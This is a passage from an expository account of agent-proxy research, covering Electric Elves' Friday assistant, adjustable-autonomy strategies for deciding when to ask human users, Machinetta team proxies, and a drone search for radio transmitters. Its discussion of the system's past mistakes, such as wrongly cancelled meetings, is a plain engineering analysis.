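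People had little influence on these arrangements in the evacuation. The commander supplied the locations, but QuickSet, not the commander, had a role and a proxy, and the proxies didn't ask the commander who should replace a lost escort or whether to skip the threat query. Scerri, Pynadath and colleagues (2003) later argued that earlier proxy architectures took too much responsibility for coordination away from team members. Some members, especially people, coordinate well and may have information that their proxies lack.

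The evacuation proxies also committed their agents to tasks without accounting for any other work or preferences those agents might have. Pynadath and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in 1999, when it made little difference because the simulated pilots had no other work. In an office, a proxy might detect that a discussion leader is missing and volunteer its user, who knows the subject but has no time to prepare. Some users would welcome this and others would not, but a proxy that asked about every trivial decision would be a nuisance. The Electric Elves therefore gave each person a second program alongside the TEAMCORE proxy. According to Pynadath and colleagues, the TEAMCORE proxy dealt only with the team's activities, while the second program assessed whether the person would be willing to accept a role.

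## How a proxy decides when to ask its user

Each person in Electric Elves also had a second program, called Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant. It made commitments on its user's behalf, such as telling colleagues that she would attend a meeting or volunteering her for a talk. For each commitment, it had to choose whether to decide for her or ask her. Researchers call this problem adjustable autonomy because the program adjusts, case by case, whether it or a person decides.

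*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) lists four decisions of this kind: whether the user will reach a meeting on time, whether she is willing to take a role, whether to close an auction for a role, and what, if anything, to order for her lunch. The decision about meetings came up most often and was the hardest. The user's proxy, Friday, could check her calendar, whether she was using her computer, and her position from infrared signals inside the building or a GPS receiver outside it. These data still didn't establish for certain where she was, let alone what she intended to do. She could have told Friday, but constant questions would have been a nuisance.

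Earlier researchers had weighed the quality of a decision against the nuisance of asking the user. Some of their programs asked whenever they were uncertain, others when a mistake could do serious harm or when asking had the higher expected utility. But most of this work concerned one program and one user. In a team, asking can also delay the user's colleagues, who may be sitting in a meeting room while Friday waits for her answer.

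### Learning from the user's choices

The first version of Friday learned when to ask from examples, an approach borrowed from an earlier meeting-scheduling assistant called CAP. For each meeting, Friday recorded about a dozen facts, such as the time, the place, the number of attendees and the seniority of the most important one. It suggested an action, then asked the user what she wanted to do and whether Friday could make such decisions without her in future. A standard program called C4.5 turned the answers into two decision trees, which are branching sequences of tests on the recorded facts. Friday used one tree to choose the action and the other to decide whether to ask.

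Tambe and colleagues tested the method on 58 meetings from users' real schedules. They made five random splits of the meetings, each with 36 for training and 22 for testing. Friday's accuracy in predicting whether it could act alone usually rose to 91%. More examples didn't improve it, perhaps because users' answers about moderately important meetings seemed inconsistent.

*Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) reports that five people then tried the system for two weeks. After ten meetings, one user's Friday stopped making mistakes in choosing actions, and he let it act entirely alone. Another user's Friday kept making mistakes, apparently because he preferred a different action each time, and he gave it no autonomy.

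These tests counted all mistakes equally, although wrongly cancelling a meeting does far more harm than wrongly delaying it by five minutes. After a few weeks of use, Pynadath and colleagues noticed that proxies had cancelled one or two meetings when their users would have preferred something else. The researchers suggested that C4.5 might be the cause, because it ignores how much harm an error does.

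### Why a timeout was not enough

A more basic problem was that users didn't always answer. If the second tree indicated that Friday should ask, Friday asked and waited indefinitely. Colleagues wasted time in the meeting room because they had received no message.

The researchers therefore added a timeout, so that Friday acted by itself if it had no answer after five minutes. This helped, but once the system was running around the clock, Scerri and colleagues saw several dramatic failures:

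- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the director of his division, because it had learned too general a rule from its examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out and it had to choose an action.
- One Friday delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give. It had again learned too general a rule, and followed it when the timeout expired.

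In the second and fourth cases, the timeout ended the waiting by leaving the decision to Friday, which was poorly equipped to make it. Friday had asked because its user was supposed to decide, and five minutes without a reply gave Friday no information about the right answer. A longer timeout would only have kept the others waiting. It would have been better to postpone the decision, with little disruption, and give the user more time to reply.

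The 50 delays came from a learned rule that Friday applied correctly, not from the timeout. One five-minute delay might have been reasonable, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance of repeated delays. For the director's meeting, Friday needed an estimate of the harm a wrong cancellation would do. Scerri and colleagues concede that C4.5 might eventually have learned to handle all these cases, but only from a very large amount of training data.

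### Planning who decides, and when

The solution was to let Friday plan a sequence of steps in advance, called a transfer-of-control strategy. The steps can hand a decision to a person or agent, take it back, or change the team's arrangements to gain time. In the notation, H means giving the decision to the human user, A means giving it to the agent, and D means a coordination change, such as delaying the meeting. A number in brackets limits how many minutes someone has control.

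| Strategy | What Friday does about a meeting |
|---|---|
| A | Decides at once |
| H | Asks the user and waits as long as necessary |
| H(5)A | Asks, waits up to five minutes, then decides |
| H(5)DH(15)A | Asks, delays the meeting if there is no answer within five minutes, waits up to 15 more, then decides |
| ADH | Tries to decide, delays the meeting if it can't do so in time, then asks |

Friday stops following a strategy as soon as whoever has control makes the decision, so it often carries out only the beginning. When the decision-tree version had learned to ask, it always followed H until the researchers added the timeout, and H(5)A after that.

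A strategy can include anyone able to make the decision, even someone outside the team. It can also hand control to a person who decides well but is often unavailable, because Friday can take control back. It is important to plan the sequence in advance because the value of each step depends on what follows. For example, one large delay may annoy people less than a series of small ones, but a program that reacts only to the present can't compare the two.

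### What a strategy is worth

Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility of a strategy from four elements:

- The expected quality of a decision at time t is Q_H(t) if the user makes it and Q_A(t) if Friday does. It reflects both the chance of a mistake and the harm the mistake would do.
- The probability density P(t) describes how soon the user is likely to respond.
- The wait cost W(t) is the miscoordination cost of having no decision until time t. It never falls as time passes, and it stops rising at a deadline, when the delay has done all the damage it can.
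- A coordination change has a value v, which is the amount of time it gains, and a fixed cost c.

If Friday decides at once, the expected utility is Q_A(0) − W(0). If it asks first and takes the decision back at time T, the expected utility is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt]·[Q_A(T) − W(T)].

The first term covers the cases where the user answers in time, each weighted by its probability, and the second covers the cases where she doesn't.

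A coordination change at time Δ sets the wait-cost clock back by v minutes. A decision of quality Q made at a later time t is then worth

Q(t) − W(Δ) − [W(t − v) − W(Δ − v)] − c.

The team has already lost W(Δ). After that it loses only the increase in W on the clock that Friday has set back, plus the loss from the change itself. These signs follow the equations that Scerri and colleagues list for whole strategies. A formula in their text reverses the two signs inside the square brackets, which would mean that waiting longer benefits the team.

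### A worked example

In the office, users took an average of about five minutes to answer a dialog box on their workstation and about an hour to answer a message sent to a handheld computer. If response times are exponential, someone who hasn't answered yet is as likely to answer in the next minute as in the first. The chance of an answer within t minutes is then 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the average response time in minutes.

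Suppose a decision is worth 10 if the user makes it and 1 if Friday does. These numbers are invented, but Scerri and colleagues do assume a tenfold difference for some decisions. If we ignore the harm done by waiting, H(5)A is worth 10 times the chance that the user answers within five minutes, plus the chance that the user doesn't. If the user hasn't answered by then, Friday can delay the meeting by 15 minutes and keep waiting.

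| | At her desk | By handheld |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an answer within 5 minutes | 63% | 8% |
| Value of H(5)A | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Chance of an answer in the next 15 minutes, if none so far | 95% | 22% |
| Value of H(5)DH(15)A, before the cost of the delay | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| The delay is worthwhile if it costs less than | 8.6 | 2.0 |

The last row is the chance of an answer during the extra 15 minutes, multiplied by the 9 points that an answer gains. If delaying the meeting subtracts 3 points, Friday should therefore delay it for a user at her desk, but not for one it can reach only by handheld. Friday loses these points only if the first five minutes pass without an answer, so the longer strategy is worth 8.7 points at the desk and 0.8 by handheld, which is less than the 1 point Friday gets by deciding immediately.

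Without wait costs, however, the best strategy of all would be H, because the user always answers in the end. This is how the first version of Friday behaved. Suppose instead that the wait cost is 0.3e^(0.3t), with t in minutes, so that it is 0.3 at the start, 1.3 after five minutes, 6 after ten and 121 after twenty. The values are then:

| Strategy | At her desk | By handheld |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 |
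| H(5)A | 5.81 | 0.43 |
| H, then A, with the best time limit | 6.94 (10 minutes) | 0.75 (1.7 minutes) |

A five-minute timeout is too short for a user at her desk, and for a user with a handheld, it is worse than not asking at all. The best time to stop waiting is when the wait cost starts rising by more than (Q_H − Q_A)/m per minute, the expected gain from waiting another minute. Friday can also postpone the meeting. If it does so by 15 minutes at the five-minute mark, the wait cost by the twentieth minute is 2.7 plus the cost of the delay, instead of 121.

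### Three lemmas

Friday can't evaluate every possible strategy, because the number of strategies grows exponentially with their length. Scerri and colleagues therefore prove three lemmas that help narrow the search.

According to the first, adding a final A improves a strategy that ends with the user in control if, at some time before the deadline, the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the user's decision and Friday's. Taking control back is therefore more attractive when wait costs rise faster, the user is less likely to respond, or Friday's judgement is nearly as good as hers.

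The lemma also implies that if wait costs rise at a steady rate and the chance of a response stays constant, Friday should never take back a decision that it was right to hand over. In the example, another minute of waiting gains about 1.8 points at the desk and 0.15 by handheld. If the wait cost rises by 1 point per minute, Friday should wait indefinitely for the user at her desk and not use the handheld at all, because the comparison between gain and cost is the same every minute. A timeout is useful when conditions change over time, such as when colleagues lose patience.

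According to the second lemma, adding a coordination change improves a strategy if the expected saving in wait costs is greater than the cost of the change. With exponential wait costs and response times, a change is most useful when the user is neither very likely nor very unlikely to respond soon. The first table, where a delay gains extra time for an answer, shows a similar pattern. Before its cost is subtracted, the 15-minute delay adds 3.1 points for a user who takes five minutes on average and 1.8 for one who takes an hour. It adds only 0.06 for a user who takes one minute, because she has almost certainly answered already. For one who takes ten hours, it adds about 0.2.

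Under the third lemma, any number of coordination changes can be optimal, depending on the wait costs, response probabilities and decision qualities. In practice, each further delay of a meeting annoys people more than the last. Each delay also slows the rise in wait costs, so the next one saves less.

Together, the lemmas imply that no strategy is best in every situation, and that a one-step strategy can be right even in a team. Scerri and colleagues expected that several strategies would be needed in the office, because a user's response time changed when she left her desk and a mistake mattered more at an important meeting. If these conditions hardly varied, a single strategy would be enough, and C4.5 might learn it from a little data.

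### A policy for each meeting

Friday chose its strategies with a Markov decision process, the model of repeated choices in which each state has a best action. For a meeting, the state includes:

- who has control of the decision, and whether the user has responded
- where the user is, which serves as a rough guide to when she will arrive
- the original meeting time, and the time remaining until the meeting as now scheduled
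- the status of the meeting.

This gives about 2,800 states per meeting, mainly because the model divides time finely. Friday can ask the user, wait, delay the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce that she will or won't attend. Asking may lead to a state in which she has responded or one in which she hasn't, with probabilities taken from her expected response time. She may also move, for example from her office to the meeting room. A delay takes effect immediately and returns the process to an earlier time relative to the meeting.

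The reward increases with the value of the meeting, and further if the user attends. It falls with the time others spend waiting for her. Rearranging the meeting and contacting her also reduce it, and contacting her by mobile phone reduces it more than using a dialog box. Weights set the relative importance of these terms. A standard algorithm then finds the policy with the highest expected total reward.

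Chalupsky and colleagues describe an example policy in their 2002 account of Electric Elves. If the user hasn't arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks her what to do. If she still isn't there at the starting time, Friday waits. Five minutes later, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes. This sequence is HD in the strategy notation. But the policy also covers every other state, so if she walks into the meeting room after Friday asks, it can choose a different action.

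The reward function prevents a repeat of the 50 delays in two ways. It lets Friday compare one long delay with a series of short ones, and Scerri and colleagues credit this comparison with preventing the failure. But they also gave a fourth delay an infinite penalty. This limit alone would have stopped the series, and a programmer could have added the same limit to the decision-tree version.

The model also assumes that any answer from the user is correct. If she asks for a 15-minute delay, Friday treats her as certain to arrive on time for the rescheduled meeting. People are often wrong about this, so the model overestimates the benefit of asking. The assumption is riskier still when users have less information than their proxies. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008), in *RIAACT*, point to disaster-response simulations in which human advice sometimes made a team perform worse.

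### Rules set by the users

Some users wanted more direct control over when Friday asked them. A user may know, for example, that she always answers if she is in her office when a meeting is due to start. She probably cannot express this as a transition probability, and Friday might need many meetings to learn it. Scerri and colleagues therefore built a tool that let users forbid or require particular states and actions.

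Some users stopped Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime by forbidding every state in which the meeting time is noon. Others forced Friday to consult them in certain situations by forbidding every action except asking. Under the policy, a forbidden state or action must have zero probability of occurring, and a required one must be certain to occur eventually from any state.

The algorithm works backwards from the user's rules, so if they forbid every action in some state, it also forbids any action that might lead there. When comparing actions, it first avoids violations, then satisfies as many requirements as possible, and only then maximizes expected utility. If a prohibition conflicts with a requirement, the prohibition takes priority, and Friday can detect the conflict and tell the user.

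Scerri and colleagues prove that a policy computed in this way obeys the prohibitions whenever any policy can. A large penalty for cancelling a meeting would give a weaker guarantee, because some other benefit could outweigh it. But the proven guarantee depends on the model including every possible transition and on Friday identifying its current state correctly. If the GPS receiver gives the wrong location, Friday may apply the wrong rule.

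To measure the effect of the rules, the researchers combined all ten that users had written. These eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 states in that version of the model and reduced the average number of permitted actions in the remaining states from 3.3 to 2.5. The number of possible strategies shrank to roughly its square root. Friday also computed its policy 28% faster, or 53% faster in an enlarged model with 4,400 states. No individual user had written all ten rules, and even the full set left most decisions to the policy.

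### Seven months in the office

Ten people in the research group used Electric Elves between June and December 2000, usually with five to ten Fridays running around the clock. The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, counting cancellations for reasons such as travel. Friday usually made half or more of these delays without asking the user.

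Chalupsky and colleagues (2002) report different totals, with 1,128 meetings monitored and 285 rescheduled, 230 automatically and 55 by hand. Neither paper explains the discrepancy. One may have counted a meeting once for each person attending, but this is a guess. By either count, Friday often acted alone and people often intervened.

In the auctions for presenters at research meetings, either an auctioneer agent or the human team leader could decide when to stop waiting for bids and pick a winner. Scerri and colleagues report seven auctions. The system decided five of them automatically, in one case after only four of the nine users had bid. People decided the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a visitor. Chalupsky and colleagues report an eighth auction, which was also decided automatically.

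A person may need to intervene in an auction even if every Friday proxy has bid correctly. Scerri and colleagues give the example of two junior researchers whose proxies rightly volunteer them for a demonstration, although the head of department wants someone more senior. Asking the two researchers wouldn't reveal the problem, so Scerri's group treated the team's autonomy separately from each proxy's and gave a human supervisor a tool for reassigning the team's roles.

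The presenter auctions also confirmed one of the model's predictions. The meetings were alike and bids arrived in a similar pattern each time, so the best strategy hardly varied. Scerri and colleagues replaced the decision process with three lines of code that waited for people's bids and then decided. In a replay of three auctions, the two versions closed the bidding within a few hours of each other.

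With Electric Elves in use, group members sent each other few emails about being late, because Friday notified the others, and nobody had to recruit presenters by email any more. When Friday's dialog box appeared, users usually had it report that they were attending, and Pynadath and colleagues found that users then felt obliged to arrive on time. Some came a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting. People also disliked having their location posted on a web page and worried about the security of the credit card numbers Friday used to order lunch.

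This is good evidence that people found the system useful enough to keep, but much weaker evidence that Friday decided correctly. A count of automatic delays includes mistaken ones, and nobody recorded what the right decision would have been for each meeting. That would have been hard to determine, because people came at the new time once Friday had announced a delay. Scerri and colleagues say that users' feedback is too subjective to show whether a decision was optimal.

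The researchers consider their strongest evidence to be that Friday never repeated any of the catastrophic mistakes after they replaced the decision trees. Its remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a few minutes too early. But this compares two periods rather than two methods on the same meetings. The new version also included penalties and limits that the researchers chose after seeing the old one fail, so we can't tell from its record with those four failures how it would handle a new kind.

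### Testing the strategies

Scerri and colleagues calculated the value of several strategies for users who stay in one place, to check the decision process against the simpler mathematical model. The last column below shows the choices Friday made under its policy, without the time limits.

| Situation | A | H | HA | HDA | Friday's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant, in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
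| Same, away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Same, at the meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large meeting, passive participant, in office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Same, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
| Same, at the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

As the model predicted, Friday never left a decision with the user permanently. The enormous losses under H come from assuming that wait costs grow exponentially, so their exact size means little. Scerri and colleagues say the match is exact except for a slight discrepancy in the first row, provided one ignores the delays at the start of a policy. They explain that Friday used these delays to reduce its uncertainty, which the simpler model doesn't represent. But four of the six policies begin with two delays, and users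 would certainly have noticed them.

A second experiment tested whether complex strategies are useful outside the office. The researchers generated random problems with between 3 and 25 possible decision-makers, including one agent that could answer instantly but less well than the others. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, it was usually best to ask the best decision-maker and wait. When it grew quickly, most of the best strategies had two steps: the best decision-maker got a brief chance to answer, and then the agent decided. Longer strategies were mainly useful when the harm grew at a moderate rate, and usually had fewer than eight steps.

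The researchers also varied the weights in Friday's reward function and counted the states in which its policy chose each action. As the penalty for making colleagues wait increased, Friday asked its user in more states at first and then in fewer. When the penalty is small, Friday's mistakes do little harm, so it can decide by itself. When the penalty is very large, Friday can't risk asking because the user might not answer.

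Changing the penalty for rearranging a meeting had a similar effect, though for a different reason. Friday can safely delay the meeting when the penalty is small, and can safely rule out a delay when it is very large. Friday also asked in fewer states when users took longer to respond, and stopped asking altogether if they took long enough.

Small changes in these weights made little difference to the policy near the settings used in the office, so rough estimates were probably good enough there. At other settings, small changes had large effects. The policy was least stable when the researchers varied the value of holding a meeting without the user. These counts treat every state equally, although some rarely occur, so they don't show how often a user would be interrupted.

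In the test closest to human-robot teams, Scerri and colleagues compared their model with measurements made by Goodrich and colleagues in 2001. Goodrich's team had measured how well remotely operated robots performed when their operator neglected them, under four control systems ranging from direct steering to full autonomy. Robots with more autonomy lost less performance as neglect increased. Scerri and colleagues described each system as a strategy and treated neglect as a low probability of response, and their calculated curves had the same general shape as the measured ones. They made these calculations after Goodrich's results were known and chose the decision qualities themselves, so the match shows that the model can describe such a team, but not that it can predict the team's performance.

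One of the model's main assumptions, that each decision is independent of the others, would also fail for an operator of several robots. Scerri and colleagues point out that a user given many decisions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly. Each Friday also ignores what the others are about to do. If a colleague's Friday is going to delay the meeting anyway, there is no reason to interrupt a second person to ask whether she will be late.

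## Machinetta: proxies for robots, agents and people

Each person in Electric Elves had two programs, a TEAMCORE proxy for teamwork and a Friday for personal decisions. Machinetta combines both functions in one proxy and gives one to every team member. This raises the question, for robots and software agents as well as for people, of whether the proxy or its member should make a coordination decision. The researchers wrote the proxy in Java and kept it light enough to run on laptops and handheld computers.

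### Three limits of the earlier proxies

The first limit was scale. In larger teams, volunteering and auctions were unsuitable for filling roles, and it was harder to decide what to tell teammates. In the radar experiment, the escort could calculate a locally optimal policy because it had only one fact to report. A rescue team has a great many facts to report, and Scerri and colleagues point out that the exponential calculation can't cover them all.

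The second limit was that the earlier proxies usually reconsidered a role only when the member performing it had failed completely. After an earthquake, however, new fires start, crews finish early and routes close, so the team needs to keep reassigning its members.

The third limit was that people had too little say in how the team worked together. A firefighter may be unable to fight a particular fire because of a limitation her proxy doesn't model. If the proxy accepts the role for her, the team will count on someone who can't do the job. Scerri and colleagues also hypothesized that people wouldn't be comfortable in such teams without a lot of freedom, though they had not yet tested this.

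A remedy for the third limit can make the first one worse, because the more coordination decisions a large team refers to people, the sooner they have more questions than they can answer. Much of Machinetta's design concerns when to involve people.

### The five components

| Component | What it handles |
|---|---|
| Communication | Messages to and from other proxies |
| Coordination | Team plans, roles and what to tell the rest of the team |
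| State | The proxy's current beliefs |
| Adjustable autonomy | Whether the proxy or its member makes a coordination decision |
| Member interface | Messages to and from the team member |

Each component hides its details from the others. For example, the communication component is built for a particular kind of network, but the coordination component receives only the available bandwidth and the cost of a message. The adjustable autonomy component uses the cost of contacting the member and the probability of a reply, as Friday did. It has no information about how the interface obtains the reply, which might come from a button on a handheld computer or directly from a robot's memory. A programmer who adds a new type of robot should therefore be able to write a new interface and leave most of the proxy unchanged.

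Interfaces for people need particular care, because people can make better use of context than robots but can also tire and miss things. A route-planning program doesn't need the reason for a route, whereas a fire chief who knows what the trucks are trying to do can adapt to help them. The researchers displayed fires and fire trucks on a map of the city and left out details that might overwhelm the chief.

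The first version of Machinetta gave each proxy as little knowledge as possible about its team member and the surroundings. Its developers had not settled how much a proxy should know, and they planned to test whether more knowledge would help. Limiting this knowledge makes a proxy easier to reuse, but leaves it with less information when it answers for its member.

### From a report of fire to a crew

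A designer still writes a team-oriented program, as for TEAMCORE. In Machinetta it contains plan templates, each describing a kind of activity without saying where it will happen or who will do it. One of Scerri and colleagues' sample plans is for fighting a fire:

| Part of the template | Content |
|---|---|
| Condition for starting | There is a fire at X |
| Condition for ending | The fire at X is out |
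| Members needed | Three to six that can fight fires |
| First step | Go to the fire, which requires the ability to move |
| Second step | Extinguish the fire, which requires being there and having the ability to put fires out |
| Constraint | The same member performs both steps |

Without the constraint, the proxies could send one truck to the fire and assign another truck across the city to extinguish it. The template doesn't specify a truck's route or parking place, since these are task decisions for the member.

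When a proxy receives a message, for example that a warehouse is burning, two algorithms determine what happens next. The first turns beliefs into plans and roles, and the second handles a role offered to the proxy's team member.

1. The communication component receives the message, and the proxy adds the fire to its beliefs.
2. The coordination component compares this belief with the starting conditions of its templates. "There is a fire at X" matches, with the warehouse as X.
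3. The proxy creates a plan instance, which is a copy of the template for this particular fire, along with the roles that the plan needs.
4. The proxy offers each role to a member with the right capabilities, by sending a message to that member's proxy.
5. The receiving proxy accepts the role, declines it or asks its member.
6. If the answer is yes, the proxy tells its member to start. If it is no, the role goes to another capable member.

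A second fire across the city would match the same template and create a separate instance with its own roles. The team can then fight both fires at once and end one plan without ending the other.

The fifth step can vary between members. The proxy of an idle fire truck can accept at once, and the proxy of a truck with an empty tank can decline. A firefighter with a handheld computer may know something her proxy doesn't, so it may ask her. The proxy weighs the situation and the kind of decision before asking, using the researchers' earlier work on adjustable autonomy, rather than referring every decision she is able to make. Waiting for her answer may leave the fire with one crew too few, much as colleagues were left waiting in a meeting room for the Fridays' users.

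Once the crew puts out the fire, the condition for ending the plan is met, and the first proxy to learn this must decide whether to tell the others. Machinetta keeps STEAM's basic protocol, but Scerri and colleagues wanted to drop its requirement that designers specify how harmful and how likely each coordination failure would be. They reduced the problem to choosing whether to send each new belief immediately or never. A proxy therefore can't wait to see whether a teammate notices for itself, as the globally optimal escort did in the radar experiment. The loss may be small, since waiting improved the results there only slightly.

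The researchers made the rule for this choice a replaceable part of the proxy so they could compare several rules in the same team. They also planned to use the plan hierarchy to narrow the choice. For example, if a belief matters only to the warehouse plan, the proxy needn't consider telling crews elsewhere.

Creating the plan also requires coordination. If two trucks see the same fire and their proxies each create an instance of the plan before hearing from the other, the team may try to recruit two crews. This matters more in a larger team, where more members are likely to notice the same event.

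### Moving roles while the work continues

STEAM replaces a member only after a critical loss, but Machinetta's proxies can also move a role when nobody has failed, if another member has become a better choice. The initial design had three layers.

In the first layer, the team-oriented program makes a simple initial assignment. It can name a member or give a rule such as "the nearest capable member" or "whoever detected the event that started the plan". If a paramedic finds an injured person, that paramedic is the obvious choice to help. In some domains, this layer may be enough most of the time.

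In the second layer, a member with a role can look for someone else to perform it. Suppose a truck is 12 minutes from the warehouse when another truck finishes its work three minutes away. The second truck can take over, which saves nine minutes and frees the first. Two members can also exchange roles. For example, a robot might hand an injured person over to a paramedic and take over the paramedic's search of another part of the building.

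The third layer transfers the responsibility for reallocating roles, so that one member can consider a whole group of them together. This can help when several roles compete for the same people. Suppose two patients need two paramedics, with these invented driving times in minutes:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Paramedic 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Paramedic 2 | 4 | 10 |

If patient A is reported first and gets the nearest paramedic, patient B has to wait for the other one, and the total driving time is 2 + 10 = 12 minutes. A command centre that considers both patients together would make the opposite assignment, for a total of 3 + 4 = 7 minutes. The two paramedics could also reach this assignment by swapping patients. With many patients, however, the best change may require a chain of exchanges among several paramedics, even when no swap between two of them would reduce the total.

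The central assignment doesn't have to be perfect, because members can still adjust it. If a paramedic arrives without the right equipment for a patient, she can exchange roles with a colleague nearby. The command centre can therefore assign roles without knowing what everyone is carrying, and the paramedics don't have to negotiate the whole assignment.

This flexibility has drawbacks that the examples leave out. Every exchange requires messages, and a truck that changes destination repeatedly may not reach any fire. Switching also becomes less useful as work proceeds. If the first truck in the example has already driven for ten minutes, it is nearer to the warehouse than its replacement and should keep going.

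### Allocating a role is itself a role

Machinetta represents the responsibility for filling a role as a role itself, so that it can move from one team member to another. When the warehouse plan needs a truck, one role is to fight the fire and another is to find somebody to fight it.

The allocation role specifies a responsibility but not the steps for carrying it out. A proxy can perform it by offering the unfilled role to one member after another. A fire chief can instead look at the map, notice that a truck is about to become free and hold the unfilled role for it, or use knowledge of the crews that no proxy has. The team treats both as performing the same allocation role, so the proxies can bring in a person without a special procedure for human intervention, and the person's proxy can apply the usual adjustable autonomy reasoning to the request.

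Somebody must also allocate the allocation role, which could lead to an endless series of such roles. A designer can prevent this with a fixed assignment like those in the first layer, for example by sending the fire chief any role the proxies can't fill. In the researchers' early scenarios, one person acted as chief for up to ten simulated fire trucks, helping to allocate roles and deciding which fires had priority.

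A parameter called maxAsked limits how many capable team members the proxies may ask to take a role. If they reach the limit and nobody has accepted, ordinary allocation has failed, so the proxies stop making offers and a person can take over the allocation role.

A simple calculation shows how strongly this limit affects the person's workload. Suppose each truck accepts an offer with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that a role is still unfilled after m offers is then 0.7ᵐ. For a fire that needs three trucks, the results are:

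| maxAsked | Chance that a given role reaches the chief | Chance that at least one of the three does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 87% |
| 5 | 17% | 42% |
| 10 | 3% | 8% |

The chief has to deal with nearly every fire if the limit is two. Raising it to ten means the chief is seldom interrupted, but the proxies may make ten offers before asking the one person who could have solved the problem immediately.

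Refusals would be correlated in a disaster, though this calculation assumes they are independent. When many fires are burning, most trucks are busy and will decline. Raising the limit then does little to fill the role and mainly delays asking the chief. The chief will also receive many unfilled roles at once, which is when a person is least able to answer quickly. A single fixed limit applies equally to a role that was declined by chance in its first few offers and to one that nobody is free to take.

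### Larger teams and other users

Machinetta's first algorithms became inadequate as teams grew. In *Coordinating very large groups of wide area search munitions*, Scerri, Liao and colleagues (2004) reported that key algorithms for relatively small teams failed in very large ones. They developed new methods for creating plans, sharing information and allocating roles, and used them to coordinate 200 simulated flying munitions that searched for ground targets in support of a crewed aircraft. Their proxies divided coordination among "coordination agents", each containing one piece of a coordination protocol.

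Later role allocation used tokens. Each token represents a role, and a member that receives one either keeps it and takes the role or passes it on. Okamoto, Brooks and colleagues (2011), in *Allocating Spatially Distributed Tasks in Large, Dynamic Robot Teams*, found that LA-DCOP, one such algorithm, worked much better for tasks in different places when robots considered the tasks they had already accepted.

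Others also adopted the software. *Multiagent Adjustable Autonomy Framework (MAAF) for multi-robot, multi-human teams* (2008) describes a military system built around Machinetta, which divides roles between robots and people. The system's developers demonstrated its technical feasibility in a realistic simulation.

### Searching for radio transmitters from the air

Machinetta also controlled real aircraft. *Transitioning Multiagent Technology to UAV Applications* (Scerri, Von Gonten and colleagues, 2008) describes a team of small uncrewed aircraft that locate radio transmitters over a large area. Such a team might look for lost hikers carrying beacons, or for military targets. Carnegie Mellon University, where Scerri now worked, developed the coordination software, and the defence company L-3 Communications integrated it with the aircraft.

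Searching the whole area by camera would take too long, so most of the aircraft carry a small sensor that measures only the strength of a radio signal. A single reading gives little information about where the transmitter is, because the strength also depends on the transmitter's power and direction, terrain distorts the signal, and signals from several transmitters may overlap. The team therefore has to combine readings from different places.

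Each aircraft's proxy divides the ground into a grid and estimates the probability, p, that each cell contains a transmitter. When a reading arrives, the proxy compares it, for each cell, with the strength it would expect from a transmitter there and updates p. It is more tolerant of readings that are too strong than of readings that are too weak, because overlapping signals are more likely to raise the strength than to lower it.

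The proxy then calculates how uncertain it is about each cell, using the standard measure of entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A cell with p = 0.5 has an entropy of 1, the maximum. At p = 0.1 the entropy is 0.47, and at p = 0.01 it is 0.08. An aircraft gains the most information by flying over cells with high entropy, so its planner searches for a path that covers as much entropy as possible. The planner can plan several kilometres ahead in less than half a second on an ordinary desktop computer. The aircraft flies only the first short piece of the path before replanning, so it can head for distant areas and still react to new readings.

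The proxies coordinate by forwarding the readings that change their own estimates most and by sending their planned paths to some of their teammates as tokens. A proxy that receives a path assumes that the other aircraft will remove some of the uncertainty along it, so its own aircraft has less reason to go there. If a path doesn't reach everyone, two aircraft may search the same ground, but the mission continues.

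This is a much looser form of teamwork than joint intentions theory describes. The aircraft do not need mutual belief about who is searching where, and each can act on a slightly different picture of the world. This suits a search in which duplicated effort wastes only a little fuel, but it would be less suitable for the helicopter company, where a pilot who missed one message could be left behind.

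Once the readings narrow a transmitter's location to a small enough area, the system sends an aircraft with a camera. A person watches the video to find and identify the transmitter.

### What changed before the aircraft flew

The core of Machinetta needed no significant changes, which Scerri and colleagues attribute to its generality. It also helped that a proxy directs an aircraft by giving its autopilot a series of waypoints, which are positions to fly to, and the autopilot controls the wings and engine. The same proxy code could therefore run in simulation and in flight, and in principle on any aircraft that can follow waypoints.

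Most of the work was on the software around the proxies. The engineers moved the system from Linux to Windows to suit their computers. They converted between the autopilot's coordinates and Machinetta's, and adjusted the units of signal strength. For messages exchanged with outside programs, they replaced Machinetta's usual network protocol, UDP, with TCP/IP, which, unlike UDP, checks that messages arrive.

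They also added a layer of safety software that checked whether every waypoint from the proxies was inside the operating area and let people override the proxies completely at any time. If an aircraft lost communication, its autopilot made it circle the last waypoint it had received.

L-3 also built a more detailed simulator than Carnegie Mellon's, which was lightweight and covered only limited conditions. L-3's simulator modelled the radio network, terrain, antennas and aircraft movement, and the engineers added wind after early flights. It ran the proxies on separate networked computers, as they would run in the real system.

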